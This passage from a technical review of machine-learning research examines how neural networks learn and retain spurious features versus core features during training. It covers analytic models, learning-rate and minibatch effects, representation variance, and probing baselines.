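LaBonte and Muthukumar use the simplified equations to estimate how long the core feature takes to catch up. They consider one representative neuron whose spurious weight is already at its fixed point, √γ, with γ = log(p/(1 − p)). Its core weight starts at a small value w₀ and grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2p(1 − p)γ

until the two weights are equal. This takes

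log(√γ / w₀) / (η·R)

steps. In the simplified model, the crossing is also when the minority margin changes from negative to positive, so it marks the moment when the decisions switch from x₃ to XOR.

At the simulation's settings, a typical core weight starts at θ/√d = 0.001. With p = 0.9, the fixed-point weight is 1.482, so the core weight has to grow by a factor of 1,482, whose natural logarithm is 7.30. The growth rate is 0.18 × 2.197 = 0.396. Dividing the logarithm by this rate gives 18.5 units of training time, or about 370 steps.

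| p | γ | 2p(1 − p) | Rate R | Steps to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 660 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 380 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 320 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 370 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.095 | 0.28 | 530 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.020 | 0.09 | 1,690 |

The times given by the formula rise steeply as p increases from 0.9, much as convergence slowed in the parity experiments. They also rise as p falls below about 0.8, so the formula predicts that the core feature takes longer to overtake a weak spurious feature than a fairly strong one.

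The reason is the assumption that a neuron's output weight equals its spurious weight. The core weight's growth rate is the square of the output weight times 2p(1 − p), a factor that measures how much gradient the examples still supply. This factor falls steadily as p rises, as one would expect if a stronger correlation slows core learning. But the assumption makes the square of the output weight equal to γ, which rises with p. When the correlation is weak, the spurious weight settles at a low value, so the output weight is equally low and the core weight grows slowly.

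At p = 0.5, γ and the rate are both zero, so the simplified neuron never learns XOR, even though Glasgow proved that networks do learn it in this case. A real neuron's output weight can grow along with its core weights, without a spurious weight. The assumption is reasonable in Phase II, where the spurious weight dominates every neuron, but it fails when the spurious feature is weak. The longer crossing times below p = 0.8 therefore result from the simplification.

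The simplified equations have another problem, even at high p, because they treat core weights as growing at a speed that the full analysis gives only as an upper limit. In the simplified model, neurons with large spurious weights learn the core feature fastest, but in the simulations, the neurons that end up with large core weights have small spurious weights. The simulation result fits the gradient calculation, since a dominant spurious weight leaves x₁ and x₂ little influence over whether the neuron is active. So the crossing time is probably best read as a rough indication of scale.

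The formula does reasonably well on that basis. It leaves out the time the spurious weight needs to reach its fixed point, which LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate separately. For a weight starting at 0.01, this adds roughly 250 steps at p = 0.9, for a total of about 620. The simulated networks that learned the core feature began to pick it up at around step 500.

Under the formula, the crossing time for a constant p grows in proportion to log d, as does the time needed to learn XOR alone, so the spurious feature delays core learning by a constant factor. If the minority share instead shrinks towards zero, R shrinks with it and the delay grows without limit. In that case, the theorem's network would still be well short of the crossing when the analysis stops.

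### Other kinds of data and smaller batches

The analysis does not depend on the features occupying separate bits, so this limitation of the Boolean experiments is less serious here. The network starts with weights in random directions, so the results stay the same even if all the inputs are rotated together and every input number mixes core, spurious and noise information. The features must still lie along perpendicular directions, which may not be true of a bird and its background.

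The restriction to values of +1 and −1 is harder to remove, since LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on it to write the gradients exactly. If x₁ and x₂ have a Gaussian distribution, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) proves that a two-layer network trained with SGD can still learn XOR from such inputs. The proof follows groups of neurons because arguments about single neurons fail in this case. Its setting has no spurious feature, so how core and spurious features compete on Gaussian data remains an open question.

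The theorem's very large batches may matter more in practice. They make each step almost the same as full gradient descent, with little of the randomness of ordinary SGD. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that this randomness reduces reliance on shortcuts, especially with smaller batches and larger learning rates. Full gradient descent gave no such benefit and may even have increased the reliance. The paper's proof covers only linear models, but experiments on deep networks agreed with it. Networks trained with small batches might therefore stop relying on the spurious feature sooner than the theorem suggests, or end up relying on it less.

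## Models and settings in which reliance on the spurious feature fades

Some studies find that reliance on the spurious feature fades even when the feature is strongly correlated with the label. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) describe its effect as transient because a classifier first aligns with the spurious feature and then becomes less aligned with it. Their model is linear and has an exact solution, so it is possible to check whether the weight on the spurious feature shrinks in absolute terms or only as a share of the total because the other weights outgrow it.

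### A linear classifier on two clusters

Half of the inputs in this model come from a Gaussian cluster on one side of the origin and half from a cluster on the opposite side. The shift vector points from the origin towards the first cluster. A fixed linear rule determines every label:

y = sign(w*·x/√d)

where d is the number of input coordinates. The rule's direction overlaps slightly with the shift vector, so most inputs in one cluster have the label +1 and most in the other have −1. Cluster membership is therefore the spurious feature. A linear classifier could get every example right by copying the direction of w*, so the spurious feature adds no information.

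Jain and colleagues train a classifier w on one new example per step, using the squared loss (y − w·x/√d)². They prove that as d grows, the randomness averages out and a few quantities describe the whole run. The most important one here is M, the overlap between the classifier and the shift vector. With time t measured as the number of examples divided by d, it follows

M(t) = M₀·e^(−t/τ_M) + M∞·(1 − e^(−t/τ_M)), where τ_M = 1/(η(v + Δ))

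Here v is the squared length of the shift vector divided by d, Δ is the variance within each cluster, and η sets the step size. The classifier's overlap with the correct rule grows on a second timescale, τ_R = 1/(ηΔ).

Their example uses v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, and cluster membership predicts 90% of the labels, so p = 0.9. The timescales are then

τ_M = 1/(0.5 × 16.1) ≈ 0.12 and τ_R = 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20

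With 1,000 input coordinates, that is about 124 examples for the spurious feature and 20,000 for the core feature. The classifier learns the spurious feature first because the inputs vary far more along the shift vector than in any other direction.

### What falls and what stays

The formula for M contains a single exponential, so M rises from near zero to its limit without ever decreasing. The cosine similarity between the classifier and the shift vector is M divided by √v and by the length of the classifier. This cosine falls because the classifier keeps getting longer as it learns the correct rule, while M stays near its limit.

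The values below follow from the paper's equations for a classifier that starts at zero. The shift's own part is M minus the contribution from the classifier's component along the correct rule.

| Time t | M | Length of w | Cosine with shift | Cosine with rule | Shift's own part of M | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0% |
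| 20 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 14% |
| no limit | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 14% |

The paper's appendix gives the limit as

M∞ = (M*β + vα)/(v + Δ)

where α = 2p − 1 = 0.8 is the average label in the positive cluster, M* ≈ 0.41 is the overlap between the correct rule and the shift vector, and β ≈ 0.11 is a constant that depends on M* and Δ. M is also the classifier's average output on the positive cluster, so the squared loss pushes it towards 0.8, the average label there.

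Even a perfect classifier would have some overlap with the shift vector, because the correct rule has a cosine of 0.10 with it. At the end of training, the component along the rule accounts for 0.45 of the 0.80, and extra weight on the shift vector accounts for the other 0.35. That extra part was 0.78 at t = 1, so by this accounting the spurious feature shrinks in absolute terms by a little over half but doesn't vanish.

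It also still determines most predictions on the minority group. On the positive cluster, the final outputs average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.36. About 1.4% of them are negative, although 10% of the labels are. The classifier therefore gets only about 14% of the minority group right, despite a cosine of 0.97 with the correct rule. The cosine is misleading because the cluster centres lie 4 units from the origin, while the spread within a cluster is only about 0.32 in each direction, so a little extra weight on the shift vector has a large effect on the output.

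More training would not help either, because the classifier that training reaches has a lower average squared loss (0.24) than the best classifier that points exactly along the correct rule (0.28), although the latter makes no errors. Squared loss penalises an output for exceeding the label, even when the predicted class is correct.

The result depends heavily on p. If the shift is large and the steps are small, the same equations give a final minority accuracy of about 99% at p = 0.6, 94% at 0.7, 71% at 0.8 and 11% at 0.9. So the spurious feature's influence on decisions is transient when the correlation is weak, much as the decoded feature faded near p = 0.6 in the Boolean runs. At p = 0.9, only its influence on the classifier's direction is transient, and the final classifier still gets most minority examples wrong.

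The spurious share also falls under logistic loss, but with that loss the core margin keeps growing until the classifier gets the minority group right. Under squared loss the margin can't keep growing, so the fall in the spurious share doesn't have the same effect on accuracy.

### Changing preferences in deeper networks and on images

Jain and colleagues also tested, in more complicated settings, whether a network's preferences change during training. They divided the data into two groups and tracked the loss or accuracy on each. If the curves crossed, the network had performed better on one group early in training and on the other later.

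The experiments on synthetic clusters used ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy loss, with two to five layers and hidden widths from 2 to 1,024 neurons. The networks first did better on the group with the stronger link between cluster and label, then on the group with more variance, and finally on the first group again, which was also the larger one. Adam, a common alternative to plain SGD, gave a similar pattern. Weight decay kept the weights small, so the networks were still doing better on the high-variance group at the end of training.

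In the handwritten-digit experiment, a two-layer network had to detect whether an image had been rotated. Digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other. The group with brighter images had the advantage at first, despite making up only 10% of the examples, but lost it later. When the share of rotated images also differed between the groups, an additional phase appeared. In CIFAR-10, the network likewise favoured the brighter group before switching to the group that made up 80% of the data.

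The results on celebrity faces were less consistent. Jain and colleagues added one layer to a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only that layer. The accuracy curves crossed for some pairs of attributes, such as predicting "young" with blond hair as the group, but not for several others.

These experiments are good evidence that a network's early preference can differ from its final one, including in nonlinear networks and on real images. They don't show what happened to the spurious feature inside the network, since the curves can cross while the spurious weight stays the same. In the face experiment, the pretrained layers were frozen, so their features could not fade.

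### A model in which minibatch noise favours the core feature

Li and colleagues object that a linear model leaves out how networks learn nonlinear features, so they model training as an evolutionary game instead. Each training example is a player that can push the weights through either the core feature or the shortcut. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss when it appears in a batch. More examples adopt the strategy with the higher payoff over time, and each example also has a small chance of switching at random.

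In their model, Li and colleagues assume that the network starts with two separate subnetworks, each already able to recognise its own feature. Their theorems therefore cover which subnetwork training strengthens, but not how the subnetworks form.

Each example gets a higher payoff when all use the core strategy than when all use the shortcut. But the two strategies interfere with a strength γ between 0 and 1, which can make the shortcut the safer choice in a mixed population. Suppose γ = 0.5, the shortcut subnetwork has a training strength of 0.4 and the core subnetwork has 0.02. The core strategy then has the higher payoff only when it already supplies more than 57% of the gradient. According to the theorem, full-batch training eventually leads the whole population to settle on the shortcut, in the limit of very rare random switches.

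Minibatches change the payoffs because examples that use the core strategy can land in the same batch by chance. Those examples then receive the full core payoff, regardless of which strategy the rest of the dataset uses, so the core strategy can start to spread. Li and colleagues prove that if the dataset is large enough, the whole population then settles on the core strategy.

The pessimistic full-batch result requires the shortcut subnetwork's strength to stay below a certain level throughout training, about 0.57 in the example above. Past that level, the shortcut's remaining benefit is so small that the core strategy needs less than half the gradient to win, and the theorem's argument favours the core feature even without minibatches. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their random batches divide up "effective" examples, weighted by their gradients, and so only approximate real minibatches.

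The paper also models the subnetworks' strengths over time with a pair of equations that include random noise, simulated from starting strengths of 0.4 for the shortcut and 0.02 for the core feature. The shortcut subnetwork kept growing when the noise from optimisation was weak, but eventually began to shrink when the noise was stronger, which the paper calls forgetting. This is an absolute decline in strength, unlike the falling cosine in the linear model.

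However, the equations build in the decline. In them, an example that uses the core strategy pushes the shortcut subnetwork backwards by an amount proportional to γ. If every example used that strategy, the shortcut's strength w₂ would change at a rate proportional to

−γ(1 + γw₂ − w₁)

where w₁ is the core strength. This is negative whenever w₁ is below 1. Minority examples do push against the shortcut in real training, but a majority example does so under squared loss only when its output overshoots the label. The simulation shows what would follow from widespread pushing in that direction, and whether it occurs is a separate question.

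The accompanying theorem on noise shows that, under certain conditions, more optimisation noise never increases the final value of w₂ − w₁. This also doesn't establish forgetting, because the difference can fall as the core subnetwork grows, even if the shortcut subnetwork keeps all of its strength.

Li and colleagues trained on a two-class version of coloured MNIST at p = 0.9, with a little noise added to the images. Both full-batch training and training with minibatches of 128 reached 100% training accuracy. They then measured how the output for each example responds to small changes in the weights, and plotted the examples along the two directions in which these responses varied most. The examples still separated by colour after full-batch training, but after minibatch training they separated by digit class and the colours overlapped.

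Test accuracy on data with the same correlation was 97.10% for full-batch training and 98.06% for minibatches. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. A network that followed colour alone would score about 90%. Even if all of the full-batch network's errors were in the minority group, it would have classified about 71% of that group correctly, compared with about 81% for the minibatch network. Full-batch training therefore fell far short of the complete reliance on the shortcut that the theorem describes.

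The plots also show only the directions with the most variation, so colour could have remained in the others. Another test suggests that colour can survive ordinary training. Li and colleagues froze a trained network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, then refitted the output layer to predict digit class and to predict colour, using a penalty that favoured few neurons. Three neurons encoded digit class and a different one encoded colour.

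### Large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues found broader evidence that reliance can fade at high p. They trained networks with different learning rates, in most cases until training accuracy reached 100%, and tested them on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. The accuracies below are the lowest and highest across the learning rates, and each is usually an average over at least three runs.

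| Dataset and network | p | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, fully connected | 0.9 | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Coloured MNIST, fully connected | 0.975 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.975 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.975 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| MNIST digits joined to CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

Larger rates generally gave higher accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable. The parity result matters most for comparison with the Boolean experiments, because it uses the same kind of data and the same majority share at which Qiu and colleagues saw the spurious feature persist. Their default learning rate was 0.0001, whereas the rates here ran from 0.01 to 0.75. (The networks and the amount of data also differed, so this isn't a direct replication.)

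Batch size had a similar effect. For ResNet-18 trained on coloured MNIST with a small learning rate, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 90.3% depending on batch size. The lowest figure matches the result for the default batch size of 100, so the gains apparently came from smaller batches. This fits the prediction about minibatch noise, but it doesn't test the game-theoretic mechanism.

Barsbey and colleagues propose a different mechanism. Early in training, a network follows the spurious feature and misclassifies the minority group. A large learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network soon makes these errors with high confidence. This raises the minority group's share of the loss, and training behaves as if minority examples had become much more common. For example, if p = 0.9 and the spurious feature gives majority examples a margin of m and minority examples a margin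 of −m, the minority group supplies 32% of the total cross-entropy loss at m = 1, 87% at m = 3 and 99% at m = 5.

This helps explain why small steps might leave the spurious feature in place. They raise the spurious margin gradually to the value that minimises the loss, whereas a large step can far overshoot that value, and the minority examples then produce a strong correction. To remove the spurious feature, and not just bring the margin back to that value, the correction would also have to disrupt the neurons that encode the feature.

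Barsbey and colleagues found some evidence of such disruption. They followed the filters in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 on coloured MNIST and sorted them by whether they responded more selectively to the digit or to the colour. At a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the filters that favoured the digit after about ten updates still did at the end of training. Those that favoured colour were much less stable. In a fully connected network, they also found that a large update reset a neuron's growing use of the spurious feature.

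Qiu and colleagues based their theory on the opposite assumption, that the spurious subnetwork remains stable while the core one develops. Both observations may be right, since they were made at very different learning rates. But the filter comparison is relative, so a filter can switch from favouring colour to favouring the digit by becoming more selective for the digit, without responding any less to colour.

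The timing of the large steps seems to matter more than their number. On CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 at different points. Lowering it after the first 1,000 steps still produced almost the full benefit. On coloured MNIST, continuing to train after 100% training accuracy hardly changed the test results at either low or high rates. In those runs, reliance on the spurious feature faded early or not at all, and longer training didn't make up for a small learning rate.

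Puli and colleagues suggested that large learning rates help by keeping margins more equal, but experiments by Barsbey and colleagues show that this can't be the general explanation. If it were, the average losses on majority and minority examples would be closer together at high rates, but they were further apart. On coloured MNIST, the majority group's loss was 0.0039 times the minority group's at a low rate and 0.0034 times at a high rate. On a dataset of paired digits, the ratio fell from 0.0095 to 0.0000074. More equal margins might still contribute on other datasets.

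### What differs between fading and persistence

Differences in loss, step size and majority share probably explain some of the disagreement. Much of the rest comes from comparing a share with an absolute amount. None of these experiments tracks the absolute spurious margin throughout training at a large learning rate, so the accuracy gains at large learning rates could reflect a smaller spurious margin, a larger core margin or both.

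| Work | Loss | Model | p | Noise in training | Result for the spurious feature | Share or absolute amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Two-layer ReLU network | About 0.9 | Batches of 64, small steps | Persisted | Absolute weights, plus a probe |
| Qiu and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Two-layer ReLU network | About 0.6 | Batches of 64, small steps | Faded | Absolute weights, plus a probe |
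| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Logistic | Two-layer ReLU network | Several constant values | Batches of 5,000 | Declined but remained | Absolute weights |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Exponential or logistic | Linear classifier | Above 0.5 | None | Share faded, weight remained | Both |
| Jain and colleagues | Squared | Linear classifier | 0.9 in the example | Single examples, averaged out in high dimension | Cosine fell, raw overlap remained | Share |
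| Li and colleagues, simulation | Squared | Two assumed subnetworks | Not a parameter | Strong optimisation noise | Shrank | Absolute strength |
| Barsbey and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Fully connected and image networks | 0.9 to 0.975 | Large steps | Decisions followed it less | Share |

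## Early-learned features take up more of the representation

The order in which a network learns features can also affect how strongly its activations represent each one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured the activations of networks that had to report several features of the same input, each through its own output. The features were statistically independent and mattered equally to the task, so if a network represented one more strongly than another, the reason had to be something other than usefulness, such as how hard the feature was to compute or how early the network learned it.

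The idea came from *What shapes feature representations?*, in which Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a network to report both an easy feature and a hard one. The network's activations closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy feature alone.

### Variance explained

Lampinen and colleagues measure the strength of a feature by how well its value predicts the activations. They fit a linear regression from the feature to every activation on one set of held-out examples, then test it on another set:

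variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the predicted activations) / (total variance of the activations)

A probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the feature from the activations. It can recover a feature perfectly even if the feature explains very little of the variance in the activations.

If a feature has two equally common values whose average activation vectors are a distance D apart, the feature contributes D²/4 to the variance.

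Lampinen and colleagues divide a feature's contribution at every checkpoint by the same denominator, the total variance at the end of training. A rising curve therefore means that the feature's absolute contribution has grown. This avoids confusing a feature's share of the variance with its absolute amount, a problem that makes the cosine in the linear cluster model hard to interpret.

### One bit against a parity of four

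In the first experiment, each input had 32 bits. The easy output was a copy of one bit, and the hard output was the parity of four others. The rest were noise. The appendix instead describes 64 inputs, with the easy bit copied across four of them, but in a separate comparison this copying widened the gap only slightly. The network had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and trained on 4,096 examples by full-batch gradient descent. The results are averages over 10 random seeds.

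The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the parity much later, and it eventually reached perfect test accuracy on both. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the parity only about 5%. Changing the easy feature therefore moved the average activations about 3.2 times as far as changing the parity.

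Learning the hard feature also increased the easy feature's variance. This variance kept growing long after the network had learned the easy feature, especially while accuracy on the parity was improving fastest.

In one run, the individual units whose activations varied most with the parity at the end of training were those that had varied most with the easy bit early on. As the network learned the parity, these units' activations also came to vary more with the easy bit. The changes that strengthened a unit's response to the parity probably also amplified its existing response to the easy bit, which may be why the feature learned earlier takes up more of the representation.

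In Qiu and colleagues' two-layer networks, by contrast, separate neurons carried the core and spurious features. Both studies encoded the two features in separate input bits, so separate inputs don't guarantee separate neurons. When features share neurons, learning a second feature can strengthen the first, a possibility that the earlier Boolean runs did not rule out.

The parity was at least as important to the output as the easy feature, despite its small variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer for either feature on every test example, without changing its answer for the other, by shifting the activations along the direction associated with that feature. Reversing the parity answer took a smaller shift. However, when they kept only the two directions with the most variance, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the parity.

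The difference in variance also affected new classifiers trained on the network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained these classifiers using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. An early-learned feature with high variance can therefore influence a new classifier even if the underlying network represents both features.

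### Training on the hard feature first

Learning order only partly explains why the easy feature dominates. Lampinen and colleagues added the easy output only after the networks had learned the parity. The parity explained more variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The final gap was narrower than when the networks learned the easy feature first.

The rest has to do with complexity, because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For the XOR of two bits, it can use an OR unit and an AND unit and subtract the second from the first. It can also use one unit for "only the first bit is on" and another for "only the second bit is on". In both cases, the XOR value explains just a third of the variance in the two units, even though both units are used only to compute XOR. The other two thirds comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR value. By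 contrast, the value of a copied bit explains all the variance in the unit that copies it.

To include this extra variance, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the regression with a separate term for each of the 16 possible patterns of the hard feature's four input bits.

| Training order | Variance from the hard feature's value | Variance from all patterns of its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still far ahead |
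| Hard feature first | Easy feature ahead by less | No gap, or a slight lead for the hard feature |

The gap disappeared only when the researchers both changed the training order and counted all the patterns. This is good evidence that order has a lasting effect, though it doesn't cleanly separate the part of the gap due to order from the part due to which patterns were counted. Counting all the patterns also somewhat favors the hard feature, because the input patterns together explained more variance than the easy feature even before training.

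An experiment that varied how common a feature was gives weaker support for the idea that learning order matters. Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier. But part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated, because a yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 when it is present in 50% of examples and 0.09 when it is present in 10%. Even if both features moved the activations equally far, the rare one would explain 64% less variance.

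### Where the bias shrinks or reverses

The gap was larger in deeper networks and in those with smaller initial weights, while layer width made little difference. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that depth increased the shortcut bias in networks' decisions.

With Adam and several other optimisers, moderate dropout (switching off random units during training) led the hard feature to take up slightly more of the representation than the easy one by the end of training. The easy feature still took up more when accuracy on the hard one had reached 90–95%, so a measurement at that point would have led to the opposite conclusion. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature kept the larger share at every dropout rate at which the network learned the task.

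Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to classify strings of nested brackets and found different biases in different parts of the network. In the last layer of the decoder, which produces the answers, the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most variance. In the encoder, which processes the input, the maximum nesting depth explained the most. In a separate task with strings of letters, features that the network had to output earlier generally took up more of the decoder's activations.

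The clearest exception came from ResNets trained on images of single objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. They learned colour first, and it briefly dominated their activations, but shape soon overtook it and stayed ahead. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, because it is the easiest of the three to learn. However, when each image included two distractor objects and each feature had only two classes, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape.

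### The baseline a probe needs

Before any training, a linear probe could recover the easy bit from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. A probe's success on the trained network is therefore no evidence that the network learned the easy feature during training, or that it retained anything it had learned.

Probes can often recover this much from untrained networks. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that random layers reduced a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that builds molecules step by step. An untrained copy gave nearly the same probe scores for every chemical property they tested, and its score for drug-likeness was within 0.005 of the trained network's. They concluded that the scores reflected the network's architecture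 and the way it received the atoms, not what it had learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained network with one that has the same architecture and random weights, using the same method on both. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced other effects. Researchers have to measure the baseline in each study because it can differ even when the hidden layers are the same sizes. Hermann and Lampinen used layers of the same sizes in 2020, but their probes recovered an easy feature from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, not 98%.

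A study of retention needs more than this one comparison, because the question is what became of something the network learned:

- the same network before training, or before fine-tuning if it starts from pretrained weights;
- the checkpoint at which the spurious feature was strongest;
- a network trained on balanced data, with p = 0.5, to show how much of the feature would be present without the correlation.

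Pretrained networks need their own baseline, as with Waterbirds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* found that pretrained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) accounted for much of what probes recovered from sentence encoders. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) adds a control for the probe itself, using tasks that only the probe can learn. A high score on these tasks means the probe is too flexible for its results to tell us much about the network.

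A probe already decodes the easy feature with 98% accuracy before training, so training could raise the accuracy by at most two points over that baseline. The probe would barely have registered the large growth in the feature's variance. For a cue this simple, researchers need a measure of size, such as variance explained or the spurious margin. The decoded correlation is more informative in the Boolean runs because a four-bit parity can barely be decoded from an untrained network.

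### Required outputs and useless cues

Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks to output both features, so the easy feature remained useful throughout training. Their results show that learning a feature early can have a lasting effect on the activations, but a spurious feature has no output of its own. Once the network has learned a core feature that fully determines the label, minimising the loss favours only a limited spurious margin, and the spurious feature's activations might not keep growing in the same way.

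The 2020 experiments are closer to that situation because the networks had a single label to predict, except for the one that predicted both an easy and a hard feature. In one set, networks learned to classify images by one feature, such as shape, while a second, such as colour, matched it in a varying share of the images. Probes generally recovered the second feature no better from the trained network than from an untrained one, and often worse. Suppression hardly changed with the correlation until the features matched in 90% of images, when the second feature became slightly easier to recover than before training. These scores were measured at the end of training, so they don't show whether the second feature had been stronger earlier.

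Hermann and Lampinen also followed a network through training on bit strings, with an easy feature that matched the label 65% of the time and an XOR feature that matched it 90% of the time. Decodability of the easy feature rose sharply at the start, then declined as the network learned the XOR feature. This resembles the fading that Qiu and colleagues saw at a majority share of about 0.6. The easy feature could already be decoded from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, so the fact that it remained decodable above the 50% chance level isn't evidence of retention.

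The network in that run had only 256 training examples and never fully learned the XOR feature. The easy feature was also useful, because the XOR feature was wrong for 10% of examples. The best classifier for these data would give the easy feature a margin of 0.62 and the XOR feature a margin of 2.20, so some of the network's remaining reliance on the easy feature was justified.

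## What happens inside image and language networks during training

Networks trained on photographs or text, unlike those trained on bit strings, have no input weights that correspond to a known feature. Studies of larger networks therefore rely on indirect signs, such as the layer at which the network's prediction stops changing or how much removing a group of neurons harms performance. These signs partly support the findings from small models. Easy features appear early in larger networks and often stay available, but there is weaker evidence that they occupy their own neurons, and few of the experiments keep tracking a network after it learns the core feature.

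### The layer at which an answer settles

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, looked for spurious features with a measure called prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer for an input stops changing. They stored every layer's activations for a sample of training images. For a new image, they found the nearest stored images at each layer and let those vote on the label. If f_k(x) is the vote at layer k, the prediction depth is

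PD(x) = min { k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) for every i > k }

If the votes in a six-layer network are, in order, healthy, ill, healthy, ill, ill, ill, the depth is 4, because the votes stay the same from the fourth layer on. Murali and colleagues treat near-ties as invalid, so many images have no defined depth early in training.

Under one definition, a spurious feature is harmful if breaking its correlation with the label would make the label harder for a given network to predict. Difficulty therefore depends on the network as well as the data. For example, a white patch whose position indicates the label makes prediction easy for a network that tracks position but doesn't help one that ignores it.

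In one experiment, ResNet-18 was trained on Domino images, which have the core picture at the bottom and the spurious one at the top. The spurious picture matched the label in every training image (p = 1). The spurious picture was then blanked out.

| Core picture | Spurious picture | Mean depth, core / spurious | Accuracy with the spurious picture blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photographs of vehicles | 3.9 / 6.8 | 99.0% |
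| Clothing | Digits | 3.9 / 2.2 | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | Photographs of vehicles | 5 / 6.8 | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters | Digits | 5 / 2.2 | 50.5% |
| Digits | Photographs of vehicles | 2.2 / 6.8 | 99.5% |
| Digits | Japanese characters, one class with a white patch | 2.2 / 1.1 | 68.8% |

The networks used the core picture when the spurious one was harder to learn, and mostly did not use the core picture when the spurious one was easier. Results for the last pair varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs. At p = 1, a network that has learned one picture gets almost no benefit from learning the other. The results therefore show which feature a network learns, but they can't show what happens to an easy feature after the network learns a harder one.

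Murali and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network, to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain is a spurious feature. After one epoch, the prediction depths already peaked at layers 4, 40 and 88. Heatmaps of the image regions that mattered at the early layers highlighted drains and irrelevant artefacts. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 stayed nearly the same height for the rest of training, while the peak at layer 88 grew as undecided images settled there.

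The trained network was better at identifying ill patients who had a drain. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for ill patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without. The average prediction depth was also lower when every ill patient in the data had a drain (53) than when none did (75).

Two other X-ray datasets took most of their ill and healthy patients from different sources, which made the source a spurious feature. Both produced a high peak in the first four layers that was visible by the second epoch. The method therefore seems useful as an early warning, which accuracy curves did not give.

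A stable early peak is weaker evidence that the network keeps relying on the drain. For an ill patient with a drain, the vote at layer 4 is "ill" because of the drain, and the vote at layer 88 would still be "ill" if the deeper layers had switched entirely to the lung. The depth is 4 whether or not they switched. Patients on whom the two features disagree would be more informative, because a switch to the core feature would change the vote partway through the network. A count of images at each depth mixes these patients with those on whom the features agree.

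An untrained network would also be a useful comparison, since neighbours in random activations can probably pick out something as conspicuous as a white patch. The trained network had an AUC of 0.74 on patients without drains, so it had only partly learned the core feature, and the stable peaks come from a network that still needed the drain.

### Simple features grow in importance

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues followed features that nobody had chosen in advance. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and looked for recurring directions in its last hidden layer. Their method approximates each image's activation vector as a sum of directions from a dictionary, with no negative amounts:

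activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₀₀₀₀d₁₀₀₀₀

Each direction d is a feature, and z is how strongly an image has it. The dictionary has 10,000 directions, about five per neuron in the layer, because networks can store more features than they have neurons.

To score a feature's complexity, Fel and colleagues fitted a linear probe for it at each of n points in the network and calculated

K = 1 − (1/n) · Σ_ℓ I_ℓ

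where I_ℓ is how much the activations at point ℓ improve the probe's prediction. If I_ℓ runs from 0 to 1 and n is 10, a feature that a probe can read perfectly from the third point onward has a complexity of 0.2, and one that only the last point reveals has a complexity of 0.9. The simple features included grass, sky, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

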